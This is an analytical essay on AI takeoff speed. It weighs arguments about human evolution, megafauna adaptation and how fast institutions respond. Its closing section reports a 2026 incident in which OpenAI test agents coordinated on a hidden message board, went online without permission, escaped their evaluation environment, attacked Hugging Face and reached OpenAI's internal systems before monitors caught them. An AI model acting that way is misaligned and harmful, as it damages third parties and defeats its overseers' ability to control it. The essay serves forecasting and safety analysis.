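Christiano's answer combines a claim about the past with one about the future. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo separates them. He gives about a 50% chance that humans would have risen less abruptly if selection had favoured culture all along, and a 30% chance that developers will keep finding every simple change that makes AI much more useful.

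To answer the first, he considered why chimpanzees have so little culture:

- Culture may not be very useful until an animal has enough other skills (40%).
- It may have been useful all along, but selection on individuals missed it (45%).
- Skills such as language may be too complex to evolve quickly (15%).

Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano. It is plausible because language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners need a reason to trust what they hear. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives, so these obstacles can be overcome.

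Copying accuracy illustrates the first explanation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and a skill dies out at the first failure, then:

expected length of the chain = 1 / (1 − *p*)

At 90% accuracy, a skill lasts ten generations on average, counting its inventor's, and at 95% it lasts twenty. This small gain in accuracy therefore doubles the time people have to improve the skill before losing it.

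This can produce a threshold in copying accuracy. Suppose that in each generation there is a one-in-fifteen chance that someone turns a skill into a better one, which can then be improved in the same way. At 90% accuracy, each skill leads to an average of 0.67 better ones, and the line of improvements eventually dies out. At 95%, the average is 1.33, and improvements can keep accumulating. This average works like *k* in Fermi's reactor. If a species' copying improved gradually, its culture would take off once the average passed 1.

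A reader of Ngo's post replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Fishing might pass the threshold long before house-building does, so the number of skills a group can keep might rise smoothly even if the change is abrupt for each skill. Ngo accepted the point and called his example an intuition rather than a proof.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disputed Ngo's framing, which implied that evolution had overlooked something. In Shah's view there was nothing to overlook, because evolution was selecting for reproductive success, not culture. He compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra for a project and learns it quickly thanks to years of physics. The physicist's progress would look sudden if measured in algebra but not if measured in physics, and it would be strange to say that they had overlooked algebra until then. Shah would expect AI to progress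 continuously as long as developers kept judging their systems by usefulness, even if they were as poor at optimising as evolution.

Ngo answered that culture eventually helps reproduction enormously, so evolution could equally be described as optimising for the right thing, but badly. AI developers could fail in the same way. For example, researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while an important idea goes unnoticed, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Developers may also be unable to train directly for the abilities they want, so they might train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader intelligence follows.

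Shah's argument about evolution is the stronger one, since what selection favours differs from what turns out to be useful much later. Ngo's worry about measurement has held up better than his comparison with evolution. Developers train AI most effectively on work that a program can check, and judgment has lagged behind, as METR's November tests found. If good judgment later appeared as a by-product of other training, it could appear abruptly because nobody had been able to target it, which is the reason Christiano himself gives.

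A reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities, got a 15% chance that Christiano's answer works, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that each further level of an argument like this adds doubt about whether it still addresses the original question.

### Pope's argument that humans escaped a bottleneck

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope entirely rejects human evolution as a precedent for AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI suddenly becomes much more general and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Pope thinks humans rose suddenly for a reason that has no counterpart in AI training.

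Nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and selection changes those very slightly each generation. Human culture let part of each lifetime's learning survive. In Pope's account, brains had been improving gradually, and the jump came when their learning began to accumulate.

He estimates the size of the effect as follows:

1. A brain makes two learning updates per second. Over a 20-year generation, that is about 1.2 billion.
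2. Evolution makes one update per generation.
3. Culture keeps one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns.

1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000

Pope rounds this down to say that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The figure depends heavily on the one-in-ten-thousand share, which he assumes rather than measures. If culture kept one part in a million, the ratio would fall to 1,200. In a reply to a critic, Pope puts the advantage at about nine orders of magnitude, which is roughly the full 1.2 billion with no allowance for what people forget.

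He also treats a brain update and a genetic update as equal, though he suggests that brain updates are probably better. The two are hard to compare because a single round of selection can shift many genes across a whole population, while a single brain update may only strengthen one person's memory of a minor detail. Children also spend much of their learning on things their parents already knew, such as walking and talking, which keeps a culture going but doesn't advance it.

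Perreault found that artefacts changed modestly faster than animal bodies. Pope's estimate is much higher because it counts learning steps, whereas Perreault measured how much artefacts had changed. If a thousand potters each learn to make the same pot, Pope's count rises by a great many steps, but Perreault's measure stays the same. Neither figure measures how fast human capability grew.

Pope's main argument requires only that a large amount of learning was being wasted until culture suddenly made it usable, so it doesn't depend on a precise number. He thinks AI has no similar store of wasted learning. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. They often train new models from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If each run used ten times as much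 as the one before, all the earlier runs combined would equal about 11% of the newest, so recovering the learning from them would add little.

### Replies to Pope

Other animals pass on more to their young than Pope's account suggests. Many learn by imitating their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. If passing on learning were so valuable and brains were already capable of it, natural selection had many earlier chances to favor it. One answer is that imitation and inherited dams convey far less information than speech. For example, a young monkey can copy how its mother opens a nut without learning why the method works.

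Cumulative culture was under way by about 600,000 years ago, but humans gained most of their power over other species within the last 100,000 years. Something else must have contributed to the later rise, perhaps language, larger populations or farming. If the bottleneck is only part of the explanation, its absence from AI training does not fully justify dismissing the precedent.

AI may not have fully escaped the bottleneck either. A deployed model can work through a problem with a user and keep notes about it, but the model itself usually doesn't change until its developer retrains it, so much of what it works out is lost. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own memory management, which shows how much retention can matter within a single task. Nobody knows whether retaining lessons across millions of tasks would bring a comparable gain.

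In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz argues that Pope's standard of evidence would rule out most arguments from past cases, because it lets people ignore a precedent whenever they understand its mechanism and that mechanism doesn't directly apply. He adds that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to reach its present state, everyone would treat that as a reason to expect AI to progress gradually.

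Pope answers that an observation supports a theory only if the theory makes it more likely. He thinks the bottleneck made a sudden human rise almost certain, whether or not intelligence in general tends to improve in jumps, so the rise is no evidence either way. If humans had not risen suddenly, that would have contradicted nearly everything he believes about how learning systems improve.

His reasoning is valid, but it requires great confidence in the bottleneck. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that intelligence tends to improve in jumps, and that this tendency would have made a sudden human rise certain. If the rise was certain even without the tendency, their estimate should stay at 20%. If the rise had only a 50% chance without it, their estimate should increase to 33%. Since we know so little about why humans rose when they did, the precedent deserves some weight, though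 not much.

Pope does not claim that a fast takeoff is impossible. He describes two ways that AI could cause one:

- AI contributes to AI research, and progress accelerates once its contribution exceeds that of people.
- AI seeks out new training data, for example by running its own biology experiments in rapid cycles.

Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human rise, because neither would suddenly make learning many orders of magnitude faster than before. Mowshowitz replies that AI improving AI is very similar to humans teaching humans, the mechanism Pope credits for the human jump. Pope sees a moderate similarity to that jump in the second route and a low one in the first. Human culture improved what people knew while their brains stayed much the same, whereas AI research can change the AI's own design.

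He also describes a limit on the second route. A model can keep improving by training on its own best answers only while there is a reliable way to tell good answers from bad, and there is no quick way to check most scientific theories or military strategies.

The first route has begun to matter. The twofold speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic is modest compared with a jump like the one humans made. It also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's expectation that self-improving systems would either stall without outside help or break through, with only a narrow range between the two. In 2021 he suggested that AI might be mediocre at improving itself for only about a month before becoming great at it. Systems that assist research without running it seem to have stayed in that middle range for longer. The estimate doesn't show whether they will remain there, because a process with *k* just below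 1 looks unremarkable until *k* passes 1.

### Hanson's extrapolation from earlier transitions

The economist Robin Hanson draws on a longer history. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he lists four occasions when a faster mode of growth began with little warning:

| Transition | Approximate date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | |
| Humans | 2 million years ago | 598 million years |
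| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1.99 million years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 9,800 years |

From these, Hanson infers that another transition may be overdue and would be substantially overdue in a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards growth would have a doubling time of a week to a month. He extrapolates this way because he thinks people who forecast from the details of a project are usually too confident, and do better by asking how similar cases turned out.

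As a mechanism, Hanson proposes that if people could scan human brains and run them as software, they could copy the software to turn computers into skilled workers almost immediately. Yudkowsky replies that this leaves out minds that are faster, larger or better designed, which he expects to matter far more than extra workers. Hanson, commenting on a draft, said that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it's negligible.

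Yudkowsky's broader objection is that people disagree about which cases are similar, and each choice gives a different forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from the growth of computing power. A contributor to an online forum grouped predictions about AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, which have so far been wrong every time. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody knows enough to predict, as Hanson did in an earlier paper, that the economy's next doubling time will be between a month and a year.

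The intervals in the table support him. Each is 200 to 300 times shorter than the one before. If the next had shrunk by the same factor, a new transition would have arrived within about 50 years of the start of industry, in the middle of the nineteenth century. Hanson's forecast is looser than this extrapolation, but it still depends on a handful of cases that combine animal evolution with economic growth.

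Yudkowsky also argues that a trend may not continue when its cause changes. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were software running on those computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the second would take 9 and the third 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe this literally, since physical limits would prevent it, but he thinks faster researchers would make progress faster than the old trend. Hanson replies that quantities such as "research difficulty" are easy to invent and hard to measure, and that forecasters should first show that these quantities work on familiar cases.

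The world economy still takes decades to double, so the new growth mode has not arrived. AI's time horizon doubles roughly every four months, but it measures the length of tasks AI can complete, not economic output. Hanson allowed a century from 2008 before the transition would be substantially overdue, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't count against his prediction.

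## Whether animals with more time to adapt to humans fared better

Africa's large mammals lived alongside humans and their ancestors for millions of years. In Australia and the Americas, large mammals met no hominins until *Homo sapiens* arrived, already a skilled hunter. In the extinctions that followed, Africa lost a much smaller share of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did. The short-window argument assumes that a weaker party needs time to adapt. The difference in losses supports the argument only if Africa's animals survived because they had adapted to humans, which researchers dispute.

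### How fast a population can follow a moving target

Biologists have a standard model of how much extra time helps a species adapt. It applies to traits such as the distance at which an antelope runs from an approaching person. An antelope that runs too late gets caught, and one that runs too early loses feeding time, so some distance in between is best. If people start throwing spears, the best distance increases, and the herd's average follows through natural selection. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed this process mathematically in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the analysis in 1995.

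*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes what happens when the best value of a trait, called the optimum, moves at a constant speed. At first the population hardly changes, because it is still close to the optimum and selection is weak. As it falls behind, selection grows stronger, until the population is changing as fast as the optimum moves. From then on it trails the optimum by a constant distance, called the lag. The population survives if animals that far from the optimum still have enough young to replace themselves.

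The simplest version of the model uses these quantities:

- k: how far the optimum moves per generation
- L: the lag between the population's average and the optimum
- V_G: the genetic variance, which is the part of the variation between individuals that their offspring inherit
- V_s: how forgiving the environment is (when V_s is large, being a given distance from the optimum does little harm)
- r_max: how fast the population would grow per generation if it were perfectly adapted (this has nothing to do with the response time *r*)

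The fastest change the population can survive follows in three steps:

1. Selection moves the average towards the optimum by V_G × L / V_s per generation. The lag stops growing once this equals k, so L = k × V_s / V_G.
2. The lag slows the population's growth to r_max − L² / (2 V_s).
3. The population can only just maintain its numbers when this growth rate is zero. Putting the lag from step 1 into step 2 and solving for k gives the critical rate, k_c:

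k_c = V_G × √(2 r_max / V_s)

Suppose that half of the variation in a trait is heritable, so that V_G is 0.5 when the trait is measured in standard deviations. If V_s is 10 and r_max is 0.1 (growth of about 10% per generation), the critical rate is 0.5 × √0.02, or about 0.07 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, the lag is about 1.4 standard deviations. If the optimum moved twice as fast, the lag would settle at 2.8 standard deviations and the population would shrink by about a quarter every generation, so 10,000 animals would die out in about 30 generations.

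Kopp and Matuszewski also find that the critical rate is proportional to the genetic variance and to the square root of the maximum growth rate. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) contains a version based on Bürger and Lynch that has no 2 under the root and would give about 0.05 in this example. The 2 belongs in the formula because it comes from the halved term in step 2, which *Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue* also uses.

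Surprisingly, the critical rate falls by half if the environment is four times as forgiving (V_s = 40). Weak selection lets the population fall far behind the optimum before it responds, and by then every animal is doing badly. Kopp and Matuszewski call this a "slippery slope". Stronger selection helps only up to a point, since very strong selection kills many animals even in a population that is well adapted on average.

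### How much change real populations can sustain

Kopp and Matuszewski think that genetic change can rarely exceed 0.1 standard deviations per generation for more than a few generations. Faster change usually comes with heavy losses. During one drought, the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches grew by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85% of the birds died.

Pagel and colleagues arrive at a lower figure. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, drawing features such as heritability from ranges found in the wild. Each population had 10,000 generations to settle before the optimum started to move. Only about 5% survived another 240,000 generations, and the typical survivor changed by 3% of a standard deviation per generation. The survivors had also received about twice as much new variation from mutation as the rest, and allowing for this reduces the figure to about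 2%. They conclude that most species can sustain no more than 2 to 4%.

Half of the simulated populations died out within 141 generations. Real populations would probably die out sooner, because the simulation restored each population to full size after every round of deaths. Breeding experiments can mislead about wild animals for the same reason. Falconer's mice changed several times faster than Pagel's limit, but no predators were killing them, and a breeder made sure that there was always a next generation.

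These limits are per generation, so animals that breed slowly can evolve less in the same number of years. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, point out that a species with long generations has to evolve more in each one to keep up with the same change per year. At 3% of a standard deviation per generation, elephants, whose generations last about 25 years, need over 800 years to shift a trait by one standard deviation. Humans gained their present power over gorillas in about 12 gorilla generations. At 2 to 4% per generation, gorillas would have shifted a trait by a quarter to half of a standard deviation in that time.

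A population in trouble can also be hard to recognize. Pagel and colleagues warn that a species may change steadily in the right direction, and appear to be keeping up, while it falls further behind every generation. The species can then go extinct abruptly.

### When the change comes in one jump

The arrival of a new predator is more like a single jump in the optimum than a steady movement. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* gives biological introductions as an example of such abrupt change. The population is suddenly far from the optimum and starts to shrink, but the optimum then stays where it is and selection brings the population closer. To survive, the population must adapt before it dies out. Kopp and Matuszewski report that it can survive only if the jump is not too large and the population starts out large.

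The numbers from the earlier example show how sharply the outcome depends on the size of the jump:

- After a jump of 3 standard deviations, the population loses about 30% of its members in the first generation. It starts growing again after about 15 generations, having fallen to roughly 14% of its original size.
- After a jump of 5 standard deviations, it would fall to about one eight-thousandth of its original size. A population of 10,000 would be down to one animal.
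- If the optimum moves the same 5 standard deviations over 100 generations, the speed is 0.05 per generation, which is below the critical rate of 0.07. The population never shrinks at all.

The same amount of change can cause extinction when it happens quickly but no decline when it is spread over more time. This is good support for the premise that a weaker party needs time, and it fits the earlier ratio of gap time to response time.

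Having more time to adapt helps less if the change never stops. A population dies out if its environment keeps changing faster than a critical rate, the fastest it can keep up with, however gradual the change looks. Humans also did not change other animals' environments at a constant rate, since they went from spears to guns to bulldozers. *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) considers a case where the optimum, the trait value best suited to the environment, moves at an accelerating rate. The loss of fitness from lagging behind it then grows without limit, and the population cannot adapt in the long run. If the optimum slows down instead, the population eventually becomes as well adapted as if the optimum had never moved.

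The model also leaves out that hunters, unlike a changing climate, react to what animals do. If deer learn to stay out of the open, people can search the woods or bring dogs, so the optimum moves partly because the deer have adapted. In other cases there may be no optimum within reach. For example, running from people at twice the distance doesn't help a gorilla if there is no forest left to run into.

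### Extinctions on the different continents

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the world's largest land mammals disappeared. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives the losses among mammals heavier than 44 kilograms as percentages of genera, which are groups of closely related species.

| Region | Genera lost | Share lost | Hominins there before *Homo sapiens* |
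|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% | Yes, from the beginning |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% | Yes, in most of it |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% | No |
| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% | No |
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% | No |

A genus counts as lost if it disappeared from the continent, even if it survived elsewhere, as five of Eurasia's nine did.

The usual explanation for this pattern is coevolution. Early hominins in Africa were poor hunters who improved gradually. Animals that were slow to notice the danger left fewer young, so their populations grew warier as the hunters improved. Eurasian animals went through the same process over a shorter time, with *Homo erectus* and later with Neanderthals. In Australia and the Americas, the traits that animals needed to survive changed suddenly when humans arrived. These animals were *naive prey*, meaning that they had no evolved or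 learned fear of the new predator.

This explanation depends on humans having caused the extinctions. The main alternative is climate change, because many of the losses in the Americas came as the last ice age was ending. But the dates fit human arrival better. In Australia, the losses were probably concentrated between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, long before those in the Americas, and people had arrived by about that time. Ground sloths disappeared from mainland North and South America by about 10,500 years ago but survived on islands in the West Indies until about 4,500 years ago. The end of the ice age affected the islands too, but people reached them much later than the mainland.

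The extinctions also mainly affected large animals. Our World in Data notes that over the past 66 million years, periods of variable climate did not put large mammals at greater risk than small ones. People prefer to hunt large animals, which also breed slowly, so their populations take longer to recover.

### Testing human history against climate

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared the two explanations country by country. They identified 177 species of at least 10 kilograms that died out, either worldwide or across a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They calculated the share of large mammal species lost in each of 229 countries and regions, then tested how well each explanation predicted it.

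The first used human history, dividing the world into three zones: sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved; the parts of Eurasia in or near where earlier hominins had lived; and the lands where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive. The second used climate, measured by how much temperature and rainfall had changed since the coldest part of the last ice age and how fast animals would have had to move to stay in the same climate.

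Human history alone accounted for 64% of the variation between countries in large-mammal extinctions, and climate alone for 20%. Combining the two accounted for only slightly more than human history did by itself, and temperature made a difference only in Eurasia. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, while Uruguay lost 78%. California lost 21 species, or 53%, although its climate had changed relatively little. South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar changes in climate at the end of the ice age, but South America lost far more of its large mammals.

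Sandom and colleagues also considered whether climate and hunting had worked together, with hunters killing off animals that were already under stress. If so, climate should have mattered most where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin, but it made no difference there. They suggest that human history may explain the link between extinctions and temperature in Eurasia. Earlier hominins could not live in the coldest parts of the north, so animals such as the woolly mammoth would have had a refuge there until better-equipped people arrived.

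The study makes a strong case that humans were the main cause, though its sample is effectively smaller than 229 countries because neighbouring countries share both their animals and their history. Sandom and his co-authors corrected for this and still found a clear effect of human history. But Africa is the only continent where hominins evolved, so even with the correction, anything else unusual about Africa would look like an effect of human history.

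It is weaker evidence that animals adapted, since the researchers did not measure adaptation. They found that a model based on their three zones predicted losses better than one that included the date when modern humans arrived, so earlier contact with other hominins does seem to matter. But they acknowledge two possible explanations that don't involve adaptation. Earlier hominins might already have wiped out the most vulnerable species, leaving fewer to lose later. Diseases might also have kept human numbers lower in Africa than elsewhere.

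### Whether Africa's survivors were only what was left

Earlier extinctions could make a comparison between continents misleading. For example, suppose two continents each start with 50 kinds of large mammal. On the first, 30 kinds disappear over several million years, and skilled hunters later wipe out 4 of the remaining 20. On the second, none disappear until skilled hunters arrive and wipe out 34. Both continents end up with 16 kinds. Someone who looked only at the period of skilled hunters would report losses of 20% and 68%, and might conclude that the animals on the first continent had learned to live with people.

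Something like this happened in Africa, at least among the largest animals. *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores* (Faith, Rowan and colleagues, 2018) examines communities of plant-eating mammals in eastern Africa over the last seven million years. The number of megaherbivores, plant-eaters weighing about a tonne or more, fell steadily from about 4.6 million years ago. Only five species live in Africa today: the elephant, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two rhinoceroses.

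Early hominins probably did not cause the decline of Africa's giant mammals. According to ASU News' *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals*, the only hominin known from the start of the decline is *Ardipithecus*, which had a small brain and no stone tools and could have hunted only small prey. Extinctions did not speed up when stone tools and butchery appeared, around 3.4 to 3.3 million years ago, or when *Homo erectus* appeared, around 1.9 million years ago. Faith and colleagues attribute the extinctions to the spread of grassland, which made trees and shrubs scarcer. Many of the lost species ate their leaves.

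Bibi and Cantalapiedra, in *Plio-Pleistocene African megaherbivore losses associated with community biomass restructuring*, looked for the cause in the sizes of individual animals. They used the teeth of 7,430 fossil animals from 61 sites, mostly in Africa, to estimate how much each animal had weighed. They reasoned that different causes would leave different patterns:

- If hunters had picked off the largest animals, the top of the size range would have disappeared, but the balance between the remaining sizes would eventually have gone back to normal.
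- If food had become scarce for everyone, animals of all sizes would have become rarer together, and the largest would have died out first because there were so few of them.
- If conditions had started to favour smaller animals, the balance would have kept shifting towards them.

Animals above about 400 kilograms became steadily rarer over roughly the last four million years, while those between 45 and 135 kilograms made up a growing share. Plant growth also seems to have fallen to about a third of its earlier level, which would have reduced the total number of animals the land could support. The best estimate for when the shift began is 3.8 million years ago, with a range from 5.5 to 2.1 million. However, further checks gave no clear reason to prefer a turning point over a steady decline.

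Bibi and Cantalapiedra use these results and those of Faith and colleagues to question the coevolution explanation. They argue that Africa's losses were comparable to those of other continents, but that most of them came much earlier. They accept that *Homo sapiens* later hunted many animals to extinction, adding to a decline that was already under way.

The early losses weaken the case for coevolution but don't fully replace it as an explanation. Faith and colleagues studied animals of about a tonne or more, whereas Sandom's low extinction figures for Africa cover animals down to 10 kilograms. The loss of giant leaf-eaters doesn't explain why so many antelopes and zebras survived. It is also unclear whether the leaf-eaters that died out were the species most vulnerable to spears. If other continents lost many of their giants over the same few million years, the early losses wouldn't set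 Africa's survivors apart from those elsewhere. Bibi and Cantalapiedra leave it to future work to establish whether other continents had similar losses.

The coevolution explanation has a more direct problem. If hominins had no noticeable effect on large animals for most of this period, those animals can't have been under much selection to fear them. Despite several million years of living side by side, the animals would have begun adapting only when hominins became dangerous, perhaps half a million years ago, judging by the oldest known wooden spears. That is still about 20,000 elephant generations, which is ample time for a fear of hominins to evolve, even at 2% of a standard deviation per generation.

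American animals had much less time. In central North America, most extinctions happened between 13,500 and 11,500 years ago. Those 2,000 years span 80 elephant generations, enough in principle for a trait to change by 1.6 to 3.2 standard deviations, but any one herd may have met people only shortly before it vanished. Nobody knows how large a change the animals needed, because bones don't show how much an animal feared people.

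Researchers still disagree about what caused the late Quaternary megafauna extinctions. Stewart, Peters and colleagues (2025) reviewed 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024 in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*. They found that most researchers belong to one of three camps, which blame climate, humans or both. They also cite a 2018 survey by Nagaoka and colleagues, in which ecologists tended to see humans as the main cause, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists mostly considered the question unresolved. Some researchers have recently argued that hominins were causing extinctions before *Homo sapiens* existed, which contradicts Faith and colleagues.

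Few now deny that modern humans played some part in the animal losses of the last 50,000 years. There is also fairly good evidence that losses were smaller where animals had been in contact with humans for longer. It is plausible that these animals survived because they had adapted to humans, but the fossils do not establish this.

### Learning within a lifetime

Animals can also adapt by learning, which is much faster than evolving. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001), in *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey*, studied moose in places where wolves and bears were returning after an absence of as little as 50 to 130 years. The moose had lost their caution, and in Scandinavia brown bears killed an unusually large number of adults at first. But around Yellowstone, mothers that had lost calves to wolves became extremely sensitive to wolf howls. The moose adjusted within a single generation,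 and the researchers concluded that returning predators were unlikely to wipe them out locally.

The moving-optimum model can treat learning as a form of plasticity, a change in an individual during its lifetime in response to its surroundings. Chevin and colleagues show that useful plasticity raises the critical rate. If behaviour makes up for half of the change in conditions, genetic change has to make up for only the other half, so the population can survive change that is twice as fast. This assumes that plasticity has no drawbacks for the animal, but a moose that keeps lifting its head to listen for wolves has less time to eat.

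Several differences may explain why naive animals in the Americas did not learn to fear humans as quickly as moose learned to fear predators. Moose were relearning the fear of a predator their ancestors had known for a very long time, and they may have inherited a readiness to learn it. No mammoth in America had an ancestor that had fled from people on that continent. A mother that loses a calf can also be more careful with the next one, but an adult killed at the first meeting learns nothing, and solitary animals have few chances to learn from each other's deaths.

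Partly learning to avoid hunters may not be enough to save an animal that breeds slowly. Suppose a population can grow by at most 5% a year, and hunters kill 8% of it each year before the animals learn to avoid them, so it shrinks by 3% a year. If the animals learn enough to reduce the kill to 4%, they survive, but if they only reduce it to 6%, they still die out, though more slowly.

The moose are good evidence that a weaker party can sometimes respond to a threat within years when evolving a response would take centuries. The time Africa's animals had to adapt may therefore matter less than what they could learn and how many lived long enough to use it.

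### Surviving without gaining control

Even on the most favourable reading, Africa's animals adapted to humans only by getting better at avoiding them. Long contact gave no species a way to limit what humans could do next. An elephant is safer if it keeps away from villages, for example, but it has no influence over how many villages people build.

Avoiding humans worked fairly well when hunters had to find and kill each animal on foot. Elephants that had coped with spears for thousands of generations had no comparable defence against rifles, and wariness is little use against farming, which takes the land animals live on. Any adaptation by African animals was to humans at an earlier stage, when the gap in power was smaller. That gap eventually became decisive in Africa, as it did elsewhere. About 47% of all living mammal species that weigh 10 kilograms or more are now vulnerable to extinction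 or worse.

The large mammals that have done best recently have done so because of human choices. Wolves, beavers and bison have multiplied in Europe since the 1960s, largely because people became more willing to live with them. The bison did not need to evolve or learn anything. By numbers, domestic cattle have done even better, with over a billion alive today, but people decide when they breed and die, and their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct.

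According to the short-window argument, people must adapt to AI in time to be safe. The animals suggest that adapting in time isn't enough, because a party can adapt well enough to survive one stage of a widening gap and still be helpless at the next. The argument from developing controls relies on people changing the stronger party's behaviour as well as their own, which no antelope did. OpenAI hopes that society and AI will "co-evolve", but in biology the word doesn't imply that the two sides stay evenly matched. Humans now decide whether elephants survive, even though the two may have coevolved for half a million years.

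Much of what people do in response to new AI systems is closer to avoidance than to control. Bank customers, for example, may learn to hang up on callers with cloned voices. They then lose less money, much as a wary antelope loses fewer young, but they gain no say in what the next voice system can do.

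## Whether human institutions can respond as fast as AI changes

The last premise of the short-window argument is that humans adapt too slowly to manage a gap that opens within years. Genetic change is too slow, since five years is a fraction of one human generation. But people respond to new dangers mainly by learning and changing their institutions, much as moose learned to listen for wolves long before they could have evolved to do so.

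Response time has three parts:

*r* = time to notice + time to decide + time to put the defence in place

An institution responds to a problem by noticing it, deciding on a defence and installing that defence. Noticing ends when someone who could act understands that there is a problem. Deciding includes working out a defence and getting the people in charge to agree to it. Speeding up one step doesn't shorten the other two. If noticing takes 50 days, deciding 30 and installing 10, instant installation would only cut the total from 90 days to 80.

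### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of how fast legislatures respond, because it covers a wide range of AI systems and its timetable is public:

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the law
- August 2024: the law enters into force
- August 2025: duties begin for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots
- August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties
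- December 2027: duties begin for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants (originally August 2026)
- August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have safety rules, such as toys (originally August 2027)

The EU took 39 months to decide on the law, and another 24 months passed before the Commission could enforce any of it against developers of general-purpose models. The last two dates come from an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), less than a week before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

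The time from proposal to enforcement is a little over 63 months. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, roughly METR's average since 2019, it doubles nine times in that period, an increase of about 500-fold. If it doubles every four months, close to METR's rate since 2023, it doubles about 16 times, an increase of roughly 65,000-fold. Postponing the first high-risk duties by 16 months allows four more doublings at the four-month rate.

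A law can still be useful after the length of tasks AI can do has doubled nine times. A rule against discrimination in hiring applies equally well whether a system can work for a minute or a week. Slow lawmaking does more harm when a danger appears that the drafters did not foresee. The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this much more urgent. Developers' duties began 32 months after that release, and enforcement powers began after 44 months.

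The EU can also move faster than this. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later, though it mostly gave companies more time. The AI Act also lets the Commission change some details without a new law, including how much computation a developer can use to train a model before extra duties apply.

### The Hugging Face attack

Companies run their own systems, so they should be able to respond much faster than legislatures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the main dates:

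- late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents going online without permission
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using the message board
- 8 July: the main part of the attack begins, and it peaks from 11 to 13 July
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack
- 19 July: another monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert
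- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly the next day

OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the peak began and about eight weeks after the first signs. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Part of the delay came from a decision on 27 June, when the on-call staff knew that agents had caused an alert but concluded that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The dates don't show how unusual the alert looked at the time, and if staff stopped every evaluation that triggered an alert, they might finish very few.

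OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it immediately paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and that it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned training run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements. That was 39 days after OpenAI had identified its agents, or about a third of the four-month doubling time.

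This defence was fairly easy to put in place because much of it already existed. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but the models in the evaluation ran without them. The 39 days therefore mostly show how fast a company can extend and strengthen familiar controls. Inventing a new kind of control could take much longer.

A nine-day response is short compared with the four-month doubling time of AI capability, but very long compared with an attack that spreads in hours. According to METR's analysis, which Forlini quotes, hundreds of agents were using one agent's way into Hugging Face within hours. On 19 July, while OpenAI was still unaware of its role, agents also gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems.

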